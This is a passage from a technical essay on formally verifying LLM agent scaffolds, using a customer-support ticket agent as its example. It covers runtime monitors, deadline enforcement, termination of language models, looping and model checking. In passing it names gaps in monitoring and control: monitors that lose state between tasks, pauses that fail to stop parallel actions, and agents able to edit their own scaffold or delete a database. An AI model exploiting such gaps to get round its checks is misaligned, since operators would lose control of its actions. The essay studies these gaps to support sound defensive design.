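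Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a corresponding theorem for agents that call tools. Ray's monitor is a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it happens. It must be sound, letting no violation through, and transparent, leaving compliant runs unchanged. Suppose a policy requires an agent to close its ticket eventually, but the agent keeps looking up the same order. After each lookup, the agent could still close the ticket and comply, so a transparent gate must allow the lookup. Since the gate's decision depends only on the past and the proposed action, it allows every lookup, and therefore the endless run. Making the gate's choices random does not help. Ray concludes that a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property that some run satisfies and whose violations the gate can recognise.

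A runtime monitor can easily recognise violations of approval and spending rules because approvals and spending are recorded. Violations of a rule such as "send no personal data to strangers" are harder to recognise because the monitor depends on a fallible judge, whose misses can add up over a long run.

### Monitors that withhold and insert actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) give the monitor more freedom. Their edit automaton can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It can hold back the program's actions while making them appear to the program to have succeeded, then carry them all out once the whole sequence has become acceptable. Database transactions work in a similar way.

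Suppose a policy requires every run that takes any action to eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor cannot enforce this, because it would have to stop the program at its first action unless that action was the audit. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action until the program attempts the audit, then releasing them in order. If the program never attempts one, no actions are released, and the resulting empty run complies with the policy.

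The audit policy belongs to a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties:

```
P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ:
    σ is in P if and only if infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in P
```

If the audit happens, every prefix that includes it complies, so the run has infinitely many compliant prefixes. If it never happens, only the empty prefix complies. The monitor can safely release the actions it has held back whenever the run so far complies, so infinitely many compliant prefixes ensure that every action is eventually released. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties. Edit automata can enforce any property in it that accepts the empty run, provided that a program can decide whether a given finite run complies. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor that must output compliant runs unchanged can enforce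 very little beyond this class.

The service requirement falls outside the class as soon as tickets overlap. Ligatti and colleagues make the point with resources that a program must eventually release, and the same pattern applies to tickets:

```
accept 1, accept 2, close 1, accept 3, close 2, accept 4, close 3, ...
```

Every ticket eventually closes, so the infinite run complies. But at least one ticket is open after every step, so the only compliant finite prefix is the empty one. A monitor that waits for a compliant point would hold everything back forever. A busy support desk's queue normally never empties.

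Withholding also works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide that the email should not have gone out. The same applies to the ticket agent's answers. An edit automaton enforces Ray's example property, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. If the payment has to go out first and is irreversible, a gate can either allow it and risk that no confirmation follows, or block it and disrupt runs in which a confirmation would have followed.

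Inserting actions is more useful to the ticket agent. A monitor can count the passes spent on a ticket and insert "pass to a person" after the fiftieth. The turn counter in the earlier proof is a monitor of this kind written into the loop, and under the same assumptions it ensures that the loop meets the service requirement for every model. This does not contradict the theorems, because the monitor is sound but not transparent. If the model would have closed a ticket on pass 60, the monitor changes a run that would have satisfied the requirement without it.

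The handover is also a substitute for the work the operator wanted. The monitor can insert a handover because doing so requires nothing from the model, but it cannot insert a correct answer to the customer. It can enforce the requirement only because "passes to a person" counts as an alternative to closing the ticket. It could not enforce "the agent eventually solves every ticket" in this way.

A monitor can also enforce more by examining what the agent plans to do. Schneider excluded such mechanisms and left open how much they could enforce. *Soteria* has the agent produce a plan and checks it before execution. One of its test rules requires an agent to read back a file after writing it. A guardrail that only blocks actions can refuse a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria checks that the later read occurs on every path by which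 the plan can finish, and checks again for unmet requirements when the task completes. This works well for handling a single ticket, but it helps less with the outer loop, which never completes and whose future tickets are unknown when a plan is made.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

A runtime monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation is visible at a definite moment, but halting the program does not prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

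Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into a theorem. They divide events into those that a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor that works by terminating the system can enforce a policy if and only if:

- every violating run has a prefix that no continuation can repair and that does not end with an only-observable event;
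- a program can decide which finite runs are beginnings of compliant ones;
- the empty run complies.

Two of their examples look alike, but the monitor can enforce only the first. That policy forbids a login for three time units after a failure, and the monitor can prevent the login that would violate it. The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three clock ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run still complies, so the monitor must not intervene. The fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick.

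In the ticket agent, the monitor controls model calls, deletions and replies. It can only observe the clock, arriving tickets, approvals, crashes and the bill for a model call. It can enforce the approval requirement because every violation ends with a deletion, which it can block. For the spending requirement, the function `wait_until_affordable` checks the allowance before each pass, because the monitor controls whether a pass begins. If the monitor checked the total only after each bill arrived, it could detect that the limit had been broken but could not prevent it.

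Which events a monitor controls depends on the scaffold, and an operator can be wrong about it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks with small programs that involved no language model. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch that had requested approval, and an action running in parallel went ahead. Some frameworks also reported a timeout for an action that later took effect.

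The ticket agent runs one action at a time, which avoids the problem with parallel branches, but its time limits on tool calls expose it to the other problem. A refund might go through after the call has timed out and the scaffold has passed the ticket to a person, who then issues the refund again. Khan's remedy is a separate gate through which every action with outside effects must pass. Schneider's theory relies on the same condition, under the name "complete mediation".

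### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The service requirement is a response property, meaning that every request of a given kind eventually gets an answer. With a deadline d it becomes a bounded response. Let done(i) mean that ticket i has closed or passed to a person:

```
response:          always ( accepted(i) → eventually done(i) )
bounded response:  always ( accepted(i) → done(i) within d )
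```

The bounded version, like any deadline, is a safety property. Its bad prefixes are the runs in which some ticket is still open after d. It is also stronger than the original, because any finite d excludes runs in which a ticket closes later than d.

With a deadline, a finite log is enough to show a violation. A log can show that a ticket has been open for 25 hours, but not that it will never close. When a ticket misses its deadline, the operator can raise an alarm, and the customer can hold the company to its promise.

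A monitor that only blocks actions still cannot enforce a deadline in hours, since a clock tick completes the violation. It can do so if it is also able to cause an action that fulfils the duty. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, add such causable actions to the theory. In their example, a user asks a company to delete some data, and the company has 30 days to comply. The monitor can only observe the request, but it can order the deletion. If nobody has deleted the data by the last moment, the monitor gives the order just before the clock tick that would make it late. The interval t between ticks has to leave enough time for this:

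```
t > (system's processing time) + 2 × (communication time) + (monitor's processing time)
```

All three times are worst cases. A support desk with a deadline measured in hours can easily meet the condition unless very many tickets are due at the same tick.

EnfGuard, the tool in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025), keeps a queue of duties with their deadlines. It removes duties that new events have fulfilled and causes an action when a deadline is at risk. It can act without waiting for the agent's next step, so it can respond when a tool call hangs, whereas an edit automaton acts only when the program attempts something. EnfGuard's rule for causing something "eventually" requires a finite bound, so an operator who wants to enforce the service requirement has to choose that bound.

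The table applies these results to the ticket agent, with two versions of the deadline:

| Requirement | Event that completes a violation | Blocking or halting | Inserting a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | a deletion | enforces it | not needed |
| Spending | the start of a pass that the allowance does not cover | enforces it | not needed |
| Service | none, since only an endless run violates it | cannot enforce it | enforces it by imposing a limit |
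| No ticket needs a 51st pass | the start of that pass | enforces it, but the ticket stays open | enforces it |
| Every ticket done within 24 hours | a clock tick | cannot enforce it | enforces it if the handover is fast enough |
| Continuity | a crash | cannot enforce it | cannot enforce it |

A deadline also cuts off work that is slow but sound, because a monitor that counts passes cannot detect whether a model is one step from a solution or going in circles. A higher limit makes this rarer but lengthens the wait for everyone else. For example, raising the limit from 50 passes to 200 quadruples the upper bound on each customer's wait, measured in model calls.

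If the agent misses a deadline that no monitor enforces, somebody will notice, but the work remains undone. The deadline also gives no reason to finish the work late, because once a run has violated a safety property, nothing it does afterward can make it comply. Closing the ticket an hour late counts the same as never closing it. An operator who sets a deadline should therefore keep the original response requirement as well.

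If the monitor enforces a 24-hour deadline by handover and more tickets arrive than the agent's allowance covers, the excess eventually goes to a person unsolved. The monitor guarantees that the handovers happen but not that anyone deals with them. Khan's definition of what a stop control should guarantee has the same limit, since it does not cover whether every action on hold eventually gets a decision.

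### Keeping the monitor's state between tasks

An agent that exits after one task can start each run with a fresh monitor, but the ticket agent's monitor must keep its state between tickets because the agent's requirements span them. The scaffold builds a new `history` for every ticket, so a monitor that relied on it would lose its record of earlier tickets. If the daily limit were 20 dollars and the monitor's total reset with each ticket, the agent could spend up to 20 dollars on each of 80 tickets, or 1,600 dollars in a day, without failing a check. The total should reset only at midnight.

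The consequences of a reset depend on what the monitor loses. If it loses an approval, it refuses a deletion it should have allowed, which is inconvenient but safe. Losing a prohibition is worse. One of Ray's example policies bars an email assistant from sending anything after its user revokes access, and a monitor that reset before the next task would let it send again. If the monitor loses a list of deadlines, it doesn't insert the handovers it was supposed to. The monitor's state therefore has to survive restarts of the scaffold as well as changes of ticket.

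The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the runtime monitors it covers provide guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) present LoopHarness, which keeps its safety state across iterations. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions has a bound that does not grow with the number of iterations.

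Schneider notes that a monitor must keep a record that grows without limit to enforce some safety properties, though policies of practical concern seem to need only modest storage. For the spending requirement, the monitor stores one total and a date. For the approval requirement, it stores the unused approvals and can discard each one after the deletion it permits, provided that no two records ever share an identifier.

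More elaborate state makes a policy harder to analyse. Ray shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test them for zero. An algorithm does exist if counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers. Such rules cover spending caps, quotas and revoked access, although a daily cap also needs a trusted clock to assign each payment to a day.

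Even a perfectly enforced policy can have a gap in its rules. The policy that *Tether* (2026) uses in its experiments has 24 rules and many exemptions. To check such a policy, an operator describes a state that should never arise, and a language model tries either to prove that the rules exclude it or to find a sequence of actions that leads to it. The proof assistant Lean checks any proof. The proof uses induction on the trace to show that no permitted action leads from a safe state to the forbidden one, so it covers runs of every finite length.

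## What can be proved about the language model inside the loop

A turn counter guarantees that the ticket agent's inner loop ends, but only by handing unfinished tickets to a person. An operator who wants the model to finish every ticket needs a guarantee about the model itself.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of a given length, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) does a fixed amount of arithmetic to compute probabilities for the next token, so this computation, called a pass, always ends. The software then uses the probabilities to pick a token. A response takes many passes and ends when the software picks a special end marker.

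Without a turn counter, the ticket agent's inner loop ends only when the network produces a certain output, just as a response does. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a model that always halts can therefore be part of an agent that may not. A termination proof would need a variant, a quantity that falls from turn to turn, and nobody knows of one inside a language model. The available theorems concern probabilities instead.

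### Tight language models

Even a single response could in principle go on forever. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*. The first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss also lands heads, forever. If it lands tails, each later step either gives tails again or ends the sequence, with equal probability. Finite sequences then have a total probability of only 1/2, and the other half has "leaked" to the infinite sequence of heads.

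Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if endless outputs have probability 0. They prove that every transformer language model with a fixed number of layers is tight. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that represent the input tokens lie in a bounded region.
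2. The layers are continuous functions, and they keep all vectors within a bounded region that is the same for every length of text.
3. The last step, softmax, turns the final vector into probabilities. It is continuous and always positive, so over a closed and bounded region the probability of the end marker has a smallest value ε, which is greater than 0.

After any text, the response therefore ends at the next token with probability at least ε. The probability that it runs past n tokens is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

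Step 2 can fail for recurrent networks, an older design whose internal numbers may grow with the length of the text. Du and colleagues construct one whose chance of ending at step t is 1/(e^t + 1). This chance is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that the output has only about a 0.70 probability of ever ending. Step 3 fails for models that can give some tokens a probability of exactly 0.

The theorem gives no useful bound because ε can be extremely small. If the network's score for the end marker can fall 50 points below the leading token's, the marker's probability after softmax can be as low as about 2 × 10^−22. The bound on average length is then about 5 × 10^21 tokens, which would take more than a trillion years to generate at 100 tokens per second.

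The theorem also assumes that the software samples from the full set of probabilities, but many systems don't. Du and colleagues give an example of a tight model with two letters. Its output starts with "a". After an "a", the next token is "a" with probability 0.7, "b" with probability 0.2 or the end marker with probability 0.1. After a "b", the next token is "b" with probability 0.9 or the end marker with probability 0.1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces "a" forever. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.9, it discards the end marker after either letter, so it never stops either.

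The theorem doesn't cover the agent loop, which exits on an event such as a closed ticket rather than on an end marker, but the argument can be extended to the inner loop. Softmax gives every token a positive minimum probability, so let ε now be the smallest of these minimums. If a sequence of 20 tokens forms a command that closes the ticket, the model writes it with probability at least ε^20 on every turn. With full sampling and a scaffold that always carries out the command, the inner loop then ends with probability 1. But if ε is one in a million, ε^20 is 10^−120. Such a guarantee is useless to an operator, especially as it relies on the model closing the ticket by accident.

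### Three stopping patterns

The useful question is how the chance of stopping changes as a run gets longer. Let h(n) be the chance that the loop stops on turn n if it has not stopped before. The chance that it is still running after n turns is a product:

```
running(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(n))
```

Three choices of h(n) give very different results:

```
constant,    h(n) = p:             running(n) = (1 − p)^n                         → 0
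slow decay,  h(n) = 1/(n + 1):     running(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n+1)

= 1/(n + 1)                         → 0
fast decay,  h(n) = 1/(n + 1)^2:   running(n) = 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ...

= (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))              → 1/2
```

The mean number of turns is the sum 1 + running(1) + running(2) + ..., where running(n) is the chance that the loop is still running after n turns. If the chance of stopping on each turn is a constant p, the sum is 1/p. If the chance of stopping decays slowly, so that the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., it grows without limit.

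| Pattern | Still running after 50 turns | After 1,000 turns | Chance of ever stopping | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, p = 0.1 | 0.5% | practically 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Slow decay | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1 | infinite |
| Fast decay | 51.0% | 50.05% | 1/2 | infinite |

Slow decay is easy to overlook. Half of its runs stop on the first turn, so most tickets look fine. The average run length depends almost entirely on the operator's turn limit. It is 4.5 turns with a limit of 50 and 9.1 turns with a limit of 5,000.

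Du and colleagues use a general test that covers all three patterns. If every h(n) is below 1, the product tends to 0 if and only if the sum h(1) + h(2) + ... is infinite. The sum is infinite for slow decay, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, but finite for fast decay, because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... never exceeds 0.65. A positive chance of stopping on every turn is therefore not enough to guarantee that a loop stops with probability 1. It is not necessary either, since a loop that can stop only on even turns, with a chance of 0.1 each time, still stops with probability 1.

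A loop terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1. This is weaker than termination, which requires every possible run to stop. The endless run of refused deletions may have probability 0, but it is still possible, so a proof that must cover every run fails. A loop that terminates almost surely can also have an infinite mean running time, as slow decay shows.

The differences between the patterns add up over a queue of tickets. If the inner loop terminates almost surely on each ticket, then it terminates on all of them with probability 1, even if there are infinitely many, because countably many events of probability 0 have a combined probability of 0. The service requirement then also holds with probability 1. Under slow decay, however, the second customer in the queue already has an infinite expected wait. Under fast decay, each ticket has an even chance of blocking the queue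 permanently, and the agent finishes one ticket on average before it gets stuck. Even if only one ticket in 1,000 never ended, an agent that handles 100 tickets a day would get stuck after about ten days on average.

For a transformer with full sampling, the minimum probability means that neither kind of decay can continue forever, but this guarantee is of little practical use. If the minimum chance per turn were 10^−22, a loop with fast decay would take 10^11 turns to reach it, and about half of all runs would still be going by then.

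### Models that repeat themselves

Measurements suggest that the chance of finishing falls as a response gets longer. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, recorded how many of 434 cases had an answer after each 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Of the 133 cases without an answer after 1,000 tokens, 31 (23.3%) had one by 2,000. Of the remaining 102, 8 (7.8%) had one by 3,000.

Such a fall may occur because the chance declines within each run, or because it stays constant within a run but differs between cases, so that the easy cases finish early and the hard ones remain. Suppose half of all tickets have a 50% chance of closing on each turn and the other half have a 1% chance. The overall chance that an open ticket closes is 25.5% on the first turn and 1.1% on the tenth, although no ticket's own chance has changed. A mixture can also reproduce slow decay exactly. If each ticket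 has its own constant chance p, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tickets still open after n turns is 1/(n + 1). Every ticket then has a finite expected time to close, but the average over all tickets is infinite because some have a p close to 0.

There is also evidence of decline within runs. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on competition mathematics problems. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. A small model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30% of responses, while the larger model looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of responses to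 hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones.

To study the cause, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on walks through a graph. At one junction, only one of five onward branches reached the goal. The training walks took that branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The network had trouble learning which branch was correct. A network that cannot tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, or 0.14 each. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most likely step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. The trained networks did loop heavily under greedy decoding. Random sampling made loops much rarer but did not correct the learned probabilities. In a version where the training walks also explored wrong branches, sampled walks were on average 2.74 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

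In a further experiment, one training walk in 1,000 did nothing but loop. As a loop went on within a single run, the network's chance of returning to the start rose towards 1, so its chance of leaving the loop fell. Without those training examples, the chance of returning stayed roughly constant. Pipis and colleagues also observed that real models' confidence in the repeated text grows with each repetition.

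Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found something similar with 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Once a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. Open models looped on up to 62% of the tasks, and models available only through a company's interface looped on about 5% to 23%. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

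Penalising repetition is meant to prevent endless output, but it can also cause it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty on tokens already used made one model's code progressively worse, and 22 of 30 attempts at a program ran to the maximum length. A length limit is more dependable and may lose almost no correct answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, one small model's responses either finished within 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy.

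These figures come from single responses, not agent loops. The ticket agent creates similar conditions because its scaffold adds every refused deletion to the history the model reads on the next turn. If repetition reinforces itself there too, the chance of closing the ticket falls with each refusal, so a constant p cannot describe the loop.

### Violations over many tasks

The same product applies to violations of a safety requirement. If each task independently has a 5% chance of a violation, the chance of no violation in n tasks is 0.95^n. This first falls below half at 14 tasks (48.8%), when at least one violation becomes more likely than not. At 0.1% per task, that takes 693 tasks, or about a week at 100 tasks a day. For any constant nonzero chance per task, the probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows.

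An agent that never stops can stay free of violations only if its chance of a violation on each task falls fast enough for the sum of those chances to be finite. Safety therefore requires the kind of fast decay that would undermine liveness if it occurred in the chance of stopping, since an agent is guaranteed to stop only if those chances have an infinite sum. Running for longer does not itself make a model's error rate fall this fast.

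If violations are not independent, a 5% chance of violation per task means only that the chance of at least one violation in 14 tasks is between 5% and 70%. It is 70% if two violations never occur in the same run, and 5% if one deployment in 20 has a flaw that spoils every task and the others have none. With such a flaw, the chance stays at 5% however long the agents run. The expected number of violations in 14 tasks is 0.7 either way, but in the second case the same few operators bear all of them. Testing a flawed deployment would reveal the flaw on the first task, whereas a test of ten tasks has a 60% chance of missing independent 5% failures.

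A violation is certain in the limit if, after every clean history, the next task brings one with at least some fixed chance q > 0. The tasks need not be independent. By the softmax argument, such a q exists for any harmful command that the model could write. If a command takes 20 tokens, a model with full sampling proposes it with a chance of at least ε^20 on each turn, so in an endless run it eventually proposes the command with probability 1. The chance per turn may be too small to matter in practice, but no amount of training can bring it to zero in a transformer of this kind, so a guarantee for an endless run has to come from something other than training.

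A runtime monitor can provide it for some requirements, such as approval. The compounding figures apply to violations that no monitor detects, such as a wrong answer to a customer.

### Rice's theorem and machines that halt

An operator cannot replace probability estimates with a tool that reads the code of any given program and decides whether it is safe. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no such tool can exist. The theorem covers every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or none do.

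No tool can determine, for every agent, whether it ever deletes a record without approval. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program M and input i, whether M halts on i. For any M and i, one can write an agent that simulates M on i and then deletes a record without approval. This agent deletes the record if and only if M halts on i, so a tool that worked for every agent would solve Turing's problem.

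Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI alignment. They assume a judge, a function that takes a model's input and output and returns true to accept the output or false to reject it. No program can determine for an arbitrary model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, and that such systems should always halt. If a model halts, a filter can run the judge on its output and replace a rejected output with a harmless one. If the model doesn't halt, there may never be an output to check. To make an agent halt, they propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty for running too long that outweighs any reward.

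Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that halting does not solve the problem. A single finite system can be checked by exhaustive search, but in the worst case the search is intractable. Certifying a property for all possible finite systems is undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. For systems that rewrite themselves, Gumbau Mezquita proves, under certain assumptions, that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that these are no longer general. Having one general system supervise another doesn't help, since the supervisor would need certifying too.

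These results concern arbitrary programs, but an operator has one agent and may choose its design. The ticket agent would meet the approval requirement with any program in place of the model, given the earlier proof's assumptions about tools. Rice's theorem does not prevent this guarantee, because there is no need to determine which programs meet the requirement.

The service requirement, by contrast, is undecidable if the scaffold has no turn counter. The model can be replaced with a program that simulates one more step of M on each turn, proposes an unapproved deletion while M is running, and closes the ticket once M has halted. The inner loop then ends if and only if M halts, so no tool can decide the service requirement for every agent with this scaffold. With a turn counter, all of these agents meet the requirement, so again there is nothing to decide. Undecidability therefore affects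 only the requirement that the scaffold leaves to the model to fulfil.

With greedy decoding and a limited context, a real language model has finitely many possible inputs, so it is not an arbitrary program either, and one could in principle check every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens already give 10^5,000 inputs. Intractability is the real obstacle to any such check, as Gumbau Mezquita concedes in the finite case.

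The argument about self-modification has a similar limit, because its theorem assumes that a rewrite can make some safe system unsafe. This assumption is false if the scaffold enforces the requirement for every model and updates can change only the model. It becomes realistic when the agent can edit its own scaffold, for example through a shell.

Halting also doesn't make an agent safe, since an agent can delete the whole customer database and then halt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable without ensuring it. Their filter needs each output to be complete before the judge evaluates it, and a limit on the length of each response achieves that. The agent's loop can then run forever, with the filter checking each action in turn.

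A support desk should not halt, so the proposed counter belongs in its inner loop, like the turn counter. A penalty for running too long would be harmful if it applied to the whole service.

### Learned certificates

Researchers have proved claims about systems with learned components, but the systems are small. Many of these proofs use a certificate, a function that proves a claim about a system if the function meets certain conditions. A variant is one example. Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one, so researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate and then check it with a conventional solver. Mistakes in training cannot lead to a false proof, because the solver would reject a certificate that fails the conditions.

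*Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) does this for ordinary programs. The network serves as a ranking function, which is another name for a variant, and the solver verifies that its value falls each time the program reaches the start of a loop. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to hardware meant to run forever. In one example, a controller repeatedly fills a buffer with seven packets and empties it. The buffer must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. To prove the first half, the network outputs 14 just after the buffer has been full, and its output falls by one per clock cycle until the buffer is full again. If the buffer never filled again, the value would have to fall forever, which is impossible.

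The networks have only two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 neurons. They were enough to prove 180 of 194 liveness tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The leading commercial tool proved 156. Training failed for all ten tasks on one design. The neural networks here serve as proofs about ordinary circuits, so the results don't show that anyone can certify a large network.

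Systems that involve chance need a different certificate, a supermartingale, which is a quantity whose expected value never rises. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train networks to act as certificates of this type. Their function V has to satisfy four conditions:

```
V(x) ≥ 0                        for every state x
V(x) ≤ 1                        for every starting state
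V(x) ≥ β                        for every unsafe state
V falls on average at x         for every other state x outside the goal
```

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The expected value of V starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so V reaches β with probability at most 1/β. With β = 20, the guarantee is 95%. It covers both safety and liveness, which an operator would like to have for each ticket.

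Kong and colleagues also trained neural controllers together with their certificates, so here the learned component is inside the loop. One controller takes a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight, in a model with three state variables. Producing it and its certificate took almost 23 hours. Among the tests that checked a given system, the largest with a full guarantee had five variables. It took about 32 hours, 27 times as long as the test with four. If each further variable multiplied the time by 27, ten variables would take about 50,000 years.

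A sampling method handled ten variables in a minute and a half, but its guarantee is weaker. It shows with very high confidence that the conditions hold in all but about 0.01% of the state space, measured under the sampling distribution, but not whether they hold in the rest. A language model's internal state has thousands of variables, far more than either method can handle.

Another obstacle, besides size, is that the fourth condition requires the average change of V from every state. Kong and colleagues calculate this from equations for the system's motion and its random disturbances, and hardware designers likewise have the exact rule that determines a circuit's next state. The ticket agent's system includes customers, and nobody has equations for what a customer will write next. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines a certificate for a particular system, policy (the rule that chooses actions) and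 specification, so the certificate may no longer be valid if any of them changes.

The certificate could be very simple. Suppose that after every possible history, the agent has a chance of at least p of closing the ticket on the next turn. Let V be 1/p while the ticket is open and 0 once it has closed. After one more turn, the expected value of V is at most (1 − p)/p, which is 1/p − 1. V therefore falls by at least 1 per turn on average, and the mean number of turns is at most 1/p. The assumption is hard to justify. A test on 10,000 tickets can estimate the average chance of closing, but the certificate requires a minimum over all histories, including those in which the model has already repeated the same refused deletion 40 times. The only known minimum that covers every history comes from the softmax argument, and it is far too small to use.

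## Proofs and model checking of agent scaffolds

Proofs about the scaffold do not require certifying the language model if they allow for any output from it, as the earlier proofs for the ticket agent did. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may choose the worst available output at each step, and describes this as the strongest position available to a method that does not depend on the model's internals.

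*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) represents the model as an arbitrary computable function. Agents write programs that may call other agents, which write programs in turn. Each call has a depth n, and the program it returns may contain only calls of depth n − 1 or lower. The depth is a variant, so a chain of nested calls ends after a limited number of levels, whatever the agents write.

Some proofs rely on assumptions about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks that each step of a workflow has what it needs from earlier steps. It assumes that a model step whose preconditions hold can produce a result that meets its postconditions. The check can expose a badly designed workflow, but it doesn't protect against the model getting a step wrong.

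### Searching every path of the ticket agent

Model checking is an automatic way to test whether every possible run of a system obeys a rule. The "model" in the name is a simplified description of the system, not a language model. It consists of states and the transitions between them, so it forms a graph. The ticket agent fits into five nodes:

```
take     →  model       the scaffold has taken the oldest ticket
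model    →  model       retry: a refused proposal or a harmless lookup
model    →  approve     a person approves a proposed deletion
model    →  close       the ticket closes or passes to a person
approve  →  delete
delete   →  model
close    →  take
```

At the node `model`, the language model's output and a person's answer determine which edge the agent follows. The search follows every edge from this node, so it covers any output from the model.

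A reachability check shows that the agent cannot delete anything before a first approval. With the node `approve` removed, there is no path from `take` to `delete`, because the only edge into `delete` starts at `approve`.

The approval requirement is stricter, since it demands an approval for every deletion. To check it, a model checker compiles the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one event at a time. This one remembers whether there is an unused approval:

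```
state       after "approve"    after "delete"    after anything else
none        unused             violated          none
unused      unused             none              unused
violated    violated           violated          violated
```

The checker then searches the product of the graph and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair: the agent's current node, and the automaton's state after reading that node. Starting from `take` with no approval, the search finds these pairs:

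```
(take, none)       →  (model, none)
(model, none)      →  (model, none), (approve, unused), (close, none)
(approve, unused)  →  (delete, none)
(delete, none)     →  (model, none)
(close, none)      →  (take, none)
```

The search reaches five of the 15 possible pairs, and none of those five contains "violated". No other pair is reachable, so the rule holds for runs of any length, including endless ones.

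Suppose a developer adds an edge from `delete` to itself so the agent can delete records in batches. The reachability test still passes, because the agent cannot reach `delete` without going through `approve`. But the product now contains the path take, model, approve, delete, delete, which ends in "violated". The checker reports this path as a counterexample, and the developer can see that the second deletion had no approval of its own.

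### The retry cycle and fairness

Checking that "every ticket eventually closes" needs a different search, because no finite path violates this property. The checker builds a Büchi automaton for the opposite claim, that some ticket stays open forever. A Büchi automaton reads infinite runs and accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. This one may move to the accepting state "still open" whenever it reads `take`, and it can stay there only until it reads `close`. A violation is a reachable cycle in the product that contains an accepting state.

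The search immediately finds one, the same endless sequence of refused deletions as before: take, model, model, model and so on. There is also a longer cycle (model, approve, delete, model) in which the agent keeps deleting records with permission and never closes the ticket.

An operator may object that no real model would retry forever. Model checkers accept such claims as fairness assumptions, which remove from the search any run that passes over some choice forever. The exact wording matters:

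- "The model does not choose retry forever" removes the short cycle but leaves the longer one.
- Weak fairness means that if a choice stays available without interruption, the agent eventually takes it. This also removes only the short cycle. In the longer one, closing the ticket is not available at `approve` or `delete`, so its availability keeps lapsing.
- Strong fairness means that if a choice is available infinitely often, the agent takes it infinitely often. Applied to the edge from `model` to `close`, it removes both cycles, and every ticket closes.

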